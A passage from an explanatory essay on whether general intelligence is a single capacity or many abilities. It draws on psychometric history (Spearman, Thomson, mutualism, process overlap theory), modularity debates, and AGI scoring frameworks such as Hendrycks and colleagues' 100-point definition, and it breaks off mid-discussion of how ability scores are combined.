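# Is General Intelligence One Capacity or Many? The Dispute, and the Charge of Parochialism in AGI Debates

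## What general intelligence means and how it could be one thing

General intelligence is whatever lets an agent cope with a wide range of tasks and situations, including ones it has never met before. Adult humans are the usual example. Philosophers have long argued about something close to it, under the names of reason and understanding. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the early twentieth century, and several AI companies now say they aim to build it. They disagree about what it is. Some hold that a single capacity lies behind everything an intelligent agent does. Others think "general intelligence" is only a label for a collection of abilities. A third group thinks it is an organised whole that is more than any collection of basic abilities, such as perceiving, remembering and predicting.

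Recent AI systems have made the disagreement matter in practice. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted what he believes is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's language model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written as computer code so that a machine can check every step. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check himself and had seen at least three others succeed. General acceptance takes longer, and on the day of the announcement the institute that offers a prize for the problem still listed it as unsolved.

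On picture puzzles, by contrast, AI models do much worse than adults. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle or matching a shape to its shadow. Adults scored 94.1% and the best AI model 49.7%. Eighty children took a shorter version. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports approximate scores of 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds, 45% for the best model and 12% for the Claude model of the time.

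These results do not all describe one system. The children's test used models from January 2026 or earlier, and as International Business Times noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement did not say which version of Claude had worked on the proof. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing the contrast in a single system. It describes Claude Fable 5 as topping most reasoning and coding leaderboards, yet the model solved only 3.5% of the paper's 85 image problems, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. Newer models may do better. Still, a system that proves hard theorems but fails where a six-year-old succeeds is no longer hypothetical, which raises the question of whether such a system has part of general intelligence, a different kind of it, or none.

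Alexandr Wang and Yann LeCun drew opposite lessons from the same proof. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He granted that other fields require their own knowledge and context, but wrote that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, responded to similar claims by pointing out that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do. He called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Wang's remark makes sense only if a system could have raw intelligence in full and still lack the know-how for a given job, while LeCun's objection works only if a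 really intelligent system would also be good at driving and housework.

### Tasks, abilities and capacities

A task is a piece of work with a standard of success, such as counting the closed loops in a photograph. An ability is something an agent can do reliably across a class of tasks, such as following any curve by eye. A capacity is whatever in the agent produces its abilities and lets it gain new ones. For example, a newborn cannot speak French but has the capacity to learn it, which a parrot lacks even if it can say *bonjour*.

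Testers see only performance on tasks. They infer abilities from that performance and the capacity from those abilities, and either inference can be wrong.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how inferring an ability from performance on a task can go wrong. Nine AI models took two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, believe and intend. In one, the player follows instructions from a person who cannot see everything the player sees. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they ignored the other person's viewpoint on 78% of trials, an error more typical of children than of adults. The other test uses films of moving triangles, and most adults describe some of the films in terms of what the triangles intend. Different models came closest to typical adults on the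 two tests, and the model that responded like an adult on the first did not on the second. Either these models have no single theory-of-mind ability, or at least one of the tests measures something else in them.

Inferring a capacity from an ability is harder still. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises this problem for ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. Models often misread the objects and shapes in a puzzle before any reasoning begins, so a low score may not show poor reasoning, just as it would be unfair to test a visually impaired person's intelligence with pictures. The same doubt applies to any conclusion about intelligence itself drawn from *BabyVision*, but not to the finding that the models see badly.

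What a system can do also depends on whether its tools count as part of it. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues let AI agents write and run their own image-analysis programs, the agents solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the problems, against 10.6% for the best model without tools. Most people would say that a calculator does not give its user a new capacity for arithmetic, but someone who can build a calculator has some capacity that an arithmetic test without tools would miss.

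The familiar names of abilities also don't always pick out one ability each. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tried to say which kinds of problem language models solve well, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He did not find a clear classification, and he expected his observations to become outdated quickly. The models find proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples, which counts against the suggestion that they are especially good at finding counterexamples.

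### Four meanings of "unified"

People who say that general intelligence is unified, or that it is one capacity, may mean any of four things:

- *Statistical unity*: across a population, one factor summarises how performance on many tasks varies.
- *Mechanistic unity*: one process inside the agent produces its performance on all those tasks.
- *Definitional unity*: one criterion covers everything that counts as general intelligence, for instance reaching goals in many environments.
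- *Constitutive unity*: the abilities depend on one another, and each is the ability it is only together with the rest.

Each of the four can hold when the other three fail, but they are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The first kind of unity is statistical, meaning that scores on different measures tend to rise and fall together. Expensive laptops, for example, tend to have better screens, better speakers and longer battery life than cheap ones, so a single quality score would predict a good deal about any laptop in a shop. The scores go together because manufacturers put good parts in expensive machines. But no one component produces both the picture and the sound, no one standard defines both a good screen and a good battery, and a speaker is still a speaker without the screen. Psychologists' *g*, the single factor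 that summarises people's scores on different mental tests, is likewise a claim about scores until someone adds a theory of what causes it.

A district of watermills illustrates mechanistic unity. Each mill has one wheel that drives both a saw and a millstone, so a single process powers all the work. Straight planks and fine flour are judged by different standards, and the saw would work just as well on another wheel. If the wheels are equally good, how well a mill saws doesn't predict how well it grinds, because the differences between mills come from the sharpness of the blade and the dressing of the stone. A mechanism that everyone shares to the same degree doesn't show up in correlations between individuals, so a human capacity of that kind could be real and important without ever appearing in test statistics.

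Mechanistic unity is also compatible with what AI researchers often call a "jagged" profile, in which a system performs far above the human level in some tasks and far below it in others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines neural networks trained on a task that requires an intermediate quantity. The networks learned a patchy version of that quantity, which was easier to read from their internal states where the task needed it than elsewhere. This patchiness explained some of their failures, but not all. Performance can therefore be uneven because a common ingredient was learned imperfectly. In large systems, according to the paper, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires or whether the system computes them, so a jagged profile still needs an explanation.

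"Vehicle" has definitional unity because one definition covers every vehicle, namely anything that carries people or goods from place to place. Bicycles, ships and balloons all qualify, though they share no mechanism or common scale of performance, and balloons could exist even if nobody had built a ship. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think general intelligence has the same kind of unity. They define it as the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, but deny that it is "a unified capacity". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier turned a related criterion into a formal measure called universal intelligence.

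The objection to ranking agents by such a criterion is that somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose system A scores 9 on proofs and 1 on pictures, while system B scores 5 on both. They tie if the weights are equal, but A wins 19 to 15 if proofs count double, and B wins 15 to 11 if pictures do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no fact about intelligence settles which weights are right, and that there are too many goals and environments for anyone to list them in a neutral way. This is convincing when each agent is better than the other at some things. It is much weaker when one agent is better at nearly everything, and they accept this themselves, granting that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure.

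Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that AI, including cases like the theorem-prover, has "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single domain. One bizarre failure therefore proves little. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody infers that humans lack general intelligence. That seems right about isolated errors, but the comparison is weaker when a system fails across a whole class of problems. The best model that Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested scored zero on 11 of their 17 kinds of visual problem. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, a gap that large makes a system less general, though not necessarily unintelligent.

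Constitutive unity, the least familiar of the four, is the kind that batting and pitching have in baseball. Someone alone in a field swinging a stick at a ball is not batting, because batting requires pitching, fielding and a score. But good pitchers are often poor batters, the two draw on different skills, and the pitcher succeeds when the batter fails, so no single test of success identifies a good performance of both. Both help to win games, but that doesn't describe what either of them is. Applied to the mind, the claim is that believing something, drawing conclusions from it and giving it up in the face of contrary evidence each require the others. On this view, a creature that could neither draw conclusions from a belief nor give it up when the evidence went against it would have no beliefs, not even simple ones.

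Constitutive unity is a stronger claim than that the parts of a mind work together. The essay *Beyond “Is AI Intelligent?”* holds that intelligence belongs to a system's architecture, meaning how its memory, planning, motivation and control are organised, and that a list of abilities leaves out how they work. Two systems might score equally on planning even though one compares possible futures and the other exploits regularities it has learned. But a system can have some of these mechanisms without others, and a working memory removed from the architecture would still be a working memory. Someone who believes in constitutive unity denies that the abilities in question are separate parts that could be removed in this way.

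### AGI and functionalism

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from the late 1990s, when Mark Gubrud used it in writing about future military technology. In the following decade, Ben Goertzel and other researchers popularized it as a name for work on machines with broad abilities, in contrast to "narrow AI" that does one job. AGI usually means a system that at least matches human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ on which tasks count. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind has described AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Goertzel holds that the concept has no intrinsic tie to human characteristics.

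The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls the most demanding version of AGI "strict AGI", which requires behaviour indistinguishable from a normal human's on ordinary cognitive tasks. A system that can prove theorems but cannot trace a line might meet OpenAI's definition if enough paid work needs proofs and little of it needs line-tracing. To be strict AGI, it would have to see well enough to trace a line and also become worse at mathematics, because either difference would distinguish it from a normal human.

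All of these definitions concern performance. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) contrasts them with definitions that require human-like processes behind the performance. The standard illustration of the difference is John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand any of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

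His main opponents are functionalists, who hold that a mind is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A clock may run on a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water, and it is a clock because of the job it does. In the same way, a state counts as a belief or a pain because of what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. If that is right, being made of silicon does not prevent a system from having a mind. A state's job includes its effects on other states inside the system, so behaviour is not all that matters, and a functionalist can treat two systems that give identical answers as different minds. Functionalism also leaves open the sense in which general intelligence is one thing. A functionalist may think that it consists of one function, of forty, or of functions that nobody could define separately.

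### The parties

Psychometricians, the psychologists who measure mental abilities, start from statistical unity, and many go on to look for a mechanism behind it. AGI scorecards, such as the recent *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), break general intelligence down into abilities and test AI systems on each, so by their standard the theorem-prover has some of the parts. A third group denies that even humans are general. They hold that what we call our general intelligence is a set of specialised skills suited to the environments we happen to live in. Rationalist philosophers in the line of Kant and Hegel defend constitutive unity, at least for sapience, the capacity to use concepts and to give and ask for reasons. On their view, a machine cannot have part of sapience without having all of it. Sceptics about AGI hold that machines cannot have general intelligence, or that present methods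 will not produce it, variously citing the lack of a body, of understanding or of common sense. Reza Negarestani, one of the rationalist philosophers, charges many of these sceptics and many of their opponents with sharing one parochial picture of the human.

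## What human and animal test scores show

The psychometricians' case for one general intelligence starts from the observation that people who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests look nothing alike, such as defining words and repeating numbers backwards. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, meaning that every correlation between the tests is above zero. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one.

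The English psychologist Charles Spearman based a theory on this pattern in 1904. He tested how well children could tell apart similar tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with their examination ranks, their teachers' opinions and ratings of their common sense. For the common-sense ratings, he asked the oldest child in a Berkshire village school to rank the others, then asked the second-oldest to do the same before the two could confer.

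Spearman's tidiest results came from a preparatory school for boys. The table shows how the boys' ranks in four school subjects correlated with one another, with their ability to tell two pitches apart and with their musical talent. Spearman adjusted the school ranks for age, and the pitch figures cover only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
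|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

All the correlations are positive, and they nearly always shrink from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and a single common factor would explain it. If classics correlates 0.9 with the factor and maths 0.8, the two subjects should correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other, provided they have nothing else in common. The same rule applies to every pair, so the ratio between any two columns should be the same in every row. The columns for classics and French come fairly close to this, with the classics figure 1.16 times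 the French one in the row for English, 1.04 times in maths, 1.02 in pitch and 1.11 in music.

Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities all depend on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether this is one thing. In 1904 he declined to discuss what the function was. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he later came to think that the factor, by then known as *g*, reflected a kind of "mental energy".

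Spearman's evidence was thin by modern standards. Among 24 children in the village school, ratings of intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at an average of only 0.38. He then corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are, and got 1.01, although no true correlation can exceed 1. The correction is sound. He checked it by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the formula gave the correct value, 1.00. But in a small sample, the correction magnifies chance errors along with the real relation. Much larger samples have since shown the same positive manifold, and *g* typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people on a given test.

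### One factor or several

Spearman himself found that Latin translation and Latin grammar had more in common than *g* could explain, as did French prose and French dictation. He thought such overlaps arose only between very similar subjects. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave these overlaps a much larger role. In the 1930s he developed a method for extracting several factors at once, and he argued for a set of primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial visualisation, in place of a single *g*.

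An invented example shows why the data did not settle the matter. Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.64, two map-reading tests also correlate at 0.64, and each vocabulary test correlates at 0.32 with each map-reading test. Thurstone's method can fit all six correlations exactly with a verbal factor and a spatial factor. But those two factors must correlate at 0.5 to account for the 0.32, so a follower of Spearman can extract a general factor from them and fit the six correlations equally well.

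Most psychometricians now accept a hierarchy that includes both a general factor, *g*, and more specific abilities. Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. John Carroll later reanalysed a large collection of studies and arranged the abilities in three levels. *Beyond Simple Averaging* describes the combined Cattell-Horn-Carroll model as having *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom.

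According to *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, the existence of *g* is now largely undisputed. That is true of *g* as a statistical factor. But whenever all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, there is mathematically always a leading component to which every test contributes positively, whatever caused the correlations. Finding *g* in a new set of positively correlated tests is therefore no extra evidence for a general capacity. Proponents of such a capacity have to show that it, rather than something else, makes the correlations positive.

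### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* that test scores can appear to share a general factor when they don't. He invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up a certain set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five. He and his students threw the full set of 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's own check for a general factor. A result near 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor, and the dice gave an average of 1.04.

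Thomson claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from many overlapping smaller ones, not that general ability was a fiction. Spearman objected, correctly, that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance to produce the result, but one such arrangement was enough to show that Spearman's check could fail. In later work, Thomson instead let chance decide which elements each test used.

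A small version of this later model is easy to work out. Suppose a mind contains 100 independent elements, which Thomson called "bonds". They might be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought. People differ in how strong each element is, and strength in one tells nothing about strength in another. Test A draws 60 elements at random and adds up their strengths, and test B does the same with 50. On average B will use 60% of its 50 elements in common with A, which makes 30. If all the elements vary equally, the expected correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

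30/√(60 × 50) ≈ 0.55

That correlation is substantial, even though the model contains no general capacity. The model also produces the hierarchy. A third test that draws 30 elements should correlate at about 0.42 with A and 0.39 with B, and one that draws 20 at about 0.35 and 0.32. In both cases A's correlation is about 1.1 times B's, which is the constant ratio that Spearman took as the mark of a common factor. The tests don't all have to share an element either. If ten tests each use half the elements, a given element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of belonging to all ten, so usually no element will, yet every pair of tests should correlate at about 0.5.

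Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends *g* by arguing that Thomson's bonds model assumes what it is supposed to explain away. Any bond can in principle help with any test, so Tredoux contends that each bond is already a small piece of general ability and that Thomson has only divided *g* into parts. Tredoux adds that the number of bonds a test uses plays the same role in the model as the test's correlation with *g*. Finally, Tredoux argues that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so using more bonds would not solve them unless something coordinated the work.

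Tredoux is right that the model needs elements with many uses, and that it leaves coordination unexplained. But a pool of reusable parts differs from a single capacity. If an injury weakened ten of the 100 elements, a test that used none of them would be unaffected, whereas damage to a single general capacity should lower performance on every test that depends on it. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) similarly argue in *Measuring mental capacity* that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

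### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, scores correlate because the tests share ingredients. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that scores could correlate even if the tests shared none, as long as abilities help one another develop. In this mutualism model, for example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from explanations, and better reasoning makes it easier to guess what a new word means.

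The model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where the same kind of equation describes species that benefit from one another. For two abilities, the growth of the first is:

dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁M₁₂x₁x₂/K₁

Here x₁ is the current level of the first ability, say vocabulary, and dx₁/dt is how fast it is growing. a₁ sets the pace of growth, and K₁ is the level vocabulary would reach by itself, given the child's genes and surroundings. The first term describes growth without help from other abilities, which speeds up at first, slows as x₁ approaches K₁ and stops there. In the second term, x₂ is the level of the other ability, say reasoning, and M₁₂ is how much reasoning helps vocabulary. If M₁₂ is zero, the term disappears and vocabulary develops independently of reasoning. With more than two abilities, the equation has one such term for each ability that helps.

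Vocabulary stops growing when x₁ = K₁ + M₁₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the child's levels of vocabulary and reasoning, K₁ is the limit vocabulary would reach without help from reasoning, and M₁₂ is the strength of that help. The same holds for reasoning with the subscripts swapped. Suppose each ability helps the other with a strength of 0.5. A child with a limit of 3 for both abilities ends up at 6 in both. Raising only the vocabulary limit to 6 raises both final levels, to 10 in vocabulary and 8 in reasoning. Across many children, even if the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels will correlate at 0.8. If the strength is only 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.2.

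Recent evidence that mental abilities strengthen each other is weak. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and reported that associative learning and fluid intelligence did so. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) dispute this in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They could not get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough for the models they used. With Ren's method, learning predicted later intelligence, but the reverse effect was not statistically significant. They then ran the analysis backwards in time, which should reverse the sign of a real effect, but the sign stayed the same. Another standard model showed no effect in either direction, and a model with no direct influence between the two abilities fitted the data very well. The reanalysis does not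 refute mutualism, but it indicates that Ren's data do not support it.

A second recent result fits poorly with both mutualism and a single *g*. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies. In the broadest, 425 Greek participants aged about 4 to 17 took tests of attention, memory, reasoning and self-awareness twice, a year apart. The average correlation between kinds of ability was 0.54, much of it because older children do better at everything, but the average correlation between changes over the year was only 0.15. After controlling for age and sex, these averages fell to about 0.16 and 0.06. If one growing capacity drove all the abilities, or if the abilities strongly reinforced one another, a child who improved a lot in one should usually have improved in others. However, the measures of change were unreliable for some abilities, which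 makes correlations between changes look smaller than they are.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that every test draws on many processes and that tests correlate because they share some of these processes. But Kovacs and Conway single out executive processes, which hold information in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. A vocabulary test and a puzzle with shapes use different specialised skills, but both need some executive control.

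These executive processes act as a bottleneck. In Thomson's model, strengths add up, so strong elements can make up for a weak one. In process overlap theory, someone who loses track of the instructions will fail an item however good their spatial skill is. If a person's executive processes succeed on half the items of a test, and their spatial processes succeed independently on 90%, they will solve about 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%. The theory also explains why tests of fluid reasoning, which make heavy executive demands, correlate so closely with *g*. On this view, *g* summarises how well the shared processes work, as a cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing them.

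Defenders of *g* point to how much it predicts. The Psychologist reports that about half of the variation in people's intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, that genes and environment both contribute substantially, and that the scores predict important life outcomes. Tredoux adds that tests as different as vocabulary and abstract pattern puzzles both correlate strongly with *g*, which he takes to reflect something universal about mental tasks. Hans Eysenck thought that reaction times on very simple tasks made Thomson's theory unlikely, and Arthur Jensen found it too vague to be directly falsifiable. Jensen's complaint is partly fair, since Thomson never committed himself to what a bond was. But the stability, partial heritability and predictive power of the scores do not favour *g* over its rivals, because the total strength of a person's bonds could have the same properties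 without being a single capacity.

Experiments that change one ability and measure the effects on others would better distinguish the models. If *g* is a single cause, raising or lowering it should change each test score roughly in line with that test's correlation with *g*, while training a narrow skill should not affect other abilities. On Thomson's model, a gain should spread only to tests that use the strengthened elements. Mutualism predicts that a gain in a growing child will spread slowly to other abilities, and that the positive manifold will strengthen with development. On process overlap theory, damage to executive processes should impair a wide range of abilities, while damage to a specialised skill should have narrow effects. Random assignment would matter because Ren's study shows how hard it is to infer influence from correlations alone. The notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling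 Model* also tentatively suggest a purely statistical test. A factor model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a flat surface within the space of possible scores, while a Thomson model with more elements than tests does not.

### Animals and brains

Researchers also look for general intelligence in animals, whose scores can't be explained by schooling. They usually give each animal several different problems, such as learning a maze, telling odours apart and getting round a barrier to reach food, and check whether individuals that do well on one also do well on the others. In a 2017 review of this work, Judith Burkart and colleagues found support for a general factor in rodents and more mixed results within primate species. They also found that primate species that did well on some kinds of problem tended to do well on others.

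Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled the correlations between tasks from many animal studies and found a low average, which they regarded as weak support for general intelligence. They also warned that applying factor methods carelessly to small data sets can produce a misleading general factor. The low average is hard to interpret because animal tests are often unreliable, which hides real correlations. But temperament and motivation can inflate correlations. A bold or hungry animal may do better on every task rewarded with food, which would produce a positive manifold without any general intelligence.

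The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues, according to an essay in The New Atlantis, that intelligence has no single dimension, because there is no evidence for a correct ranking of a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Burkart's comparison suggests that a rough ranking may be possible among primates, which have similar bodies and ways of life, but it gives no basis for ranking octopuses. Similarly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that IQ tests at best indicate a wider set of abilities in humans. Another kind of system might solve the test puzzles without having those other abilities, and a common factor in AI models' scores would need its own explanation.

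Brain scans give some support to a shared mechanism. The neuroscientist John Duncan identified a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, now known as the multiple-demand network, that become active during many kinds of demanding task. Damage to these regions tends to lower fluid intelligence. But these findings fit process overlap theory at least as well as a single *g*, since one network can carry out several executive processes.

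Adam Hampshire and colleagues argued in 2012 that the network is divided. They combined scans of a small group with test scores from a very large online sample, and concluded that short-term memory and reasoning depend on different brain networks, with a third component for verbal ability. In their view, tests correlate mainly because most use more than one network. Critics replied that the method assumed the components were unrelated, which rules out *g* in advance, and that the scanned group was too small to support the conclusion. The objection about method is serious because, as with Thurstone's factors, the same scores may fit correlated components with a *g* above them equally well.

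### Specialised mechanisms and Fodor's objection

Some psychologists think that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms. Howard Gardner argued that humans are predisposed to perform particular intellectual operations rather than equipped with an all-purpose information processor. He proposed separate intelligences for language, music, movement, understanding other people and several other domains. As evidence, he cited brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and prodigies who excel in only one. These cases show that one ability can be much stronger or weaker than a person's others, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model also allows, but not that the abilities are unrelated in most people. Gardner's theory remains disputed for lack of empirical support.

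Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that natural selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms, each suited to a problem that our ancestors met repeatedly. What counts as success differs from problem to problem, so a good rule for choosing food is useless for choosing a mate. A learner with no built-in guidance would also face far too many possibilities to try.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Shown A, K, 4 and 7, people must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult and the cards describe a beer drinker, a cola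 drinker, an adult and a child. Cosmides and Tooby explain this by a mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Critics reply that people are testing whether a rule is true in the first puzzle but looking for someone who might be breaking a rule in the second, which a general reasoner might also find easier.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that only part of the mind is made up of specialised mechanisms, which he called modules. Perception and language, he argued, work through fast, automatic modules with little access to what else a person knows. For example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after someone has measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal does not reach the visual system.

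Forming beliefs is different, according to Fodor, because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant. Someone deciding whether the milk in the fridge is safe may consider its smell and the date on the carton, but also a power cut last night or a flatmate's habit of refilling old cartons. No one could list in advance which facts a milk-judging module would need. People also judge how well a belief fits with everything else they believe, for example whether it makes their beliefs as a whole simpler. A module with access only to its own store of information could not do that.

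Fodor later added an objection to Cosmides and Tooby in particular. A mechanism for detecting cheats can work only on situations that involve an exchange, so something has to recognise those situations first. Recognising them may take nearly any kind of knowledge, since a smile, a contract and a borrowed lawnmower can all be part of an exchange. If another module recognises them, the same question arises about what selects that module's input.

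Defenders of modules, such as the anthropologist Dan Sperber, answer that modules can pass results to one another and compete for attention, so information can travel widely without a central reasoner. They also point out that people often overlook relevant facts, and that scientists' careful weighing of evidence is a poor model of everyday belief. These replies make a mind of many modules more plausible than Fodor allowed, but its defenders still have to explain how people so often think of a relevant fact, such as the power cut, at the right moment.

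Even if Fodor is right, the openness he describes is not *g*. It could be much the same in every healthy adult, like the equally good wheels of the watermills, and so contribute little to test correlations. Conversely, a mind made entirely of modules could show a strong positive manifold if the modules shared parts or helped one another develop.

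## Adding up the abilities of AI systems

Psychometricians start from a list of mental abilities and ask why people's scores on them rise and fall together. Some AI researchers use much the same list and add up the scores. The clearest example is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

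They divide this into ten abilities, loosely following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. The points for each ability are split among narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), theory of mind (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1), which here means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 7 of these 10 points, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

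A person assigns these points by judging whether a system can do each kind of task, which the paper describes with examples. The grader uses the best tests available at the time, not a fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. The table shows the paper's points for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
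|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both totals are out of date, because developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5, but the table still shows how the method works. Skill beyond that of a highly proficient adult earns no extra points, so a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5. Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither could reliably retain what a user had taught it the day before.

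A list of abilities borrowed from psychology has the advantage of not being designed to make an AI system look good. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that a developer can't drop the areas where its model does badly without openly changing the definition. But the audit distinguishes the theory's origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them. It adds that breadth in this definition means covering many areas, which is different from handling conditions new to the system. Handling unfamiliar conditions is a large part of what people usually mean by general intelligence.

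Psychologists built the list from differences between people, so it may leave out abilities that all healthy adults share, such as recognising a chair from behind. A machine might lack those abilities entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including many tasks that almost any adult finds easy, such as recalling yesterday's conversation. But this makes their list depend more on their own judgement and less on a century of test data.

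Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026, and Google announced it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving AI systems and a demographically representative sample of people the same tasks for each faculty, then locating each system within the range of human scores. That would show whether a system beats 20% of people or 95%, which a comparison with one imagined educated adult can't show.

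Both lists draw on human psychology and have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently. If DeepMind's faculties counted equally, understanding other people would make up 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind 2 points out of 100 and count some other social skills under general knowledge and vision. Mathematics makes up a tenth of their score but is not a separate faculty on DeepMind's list.

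### The choice of formula

Suppose everyone agreed on a list of three abilities, and system A scored 90, 90 and 10 on them while system B scored 60 on all three. Which system has more general intelligence would still depend on how the scores are combined.

| Way of combining the scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |
| Average with the third ability weighing 60% | 42 | 60 |

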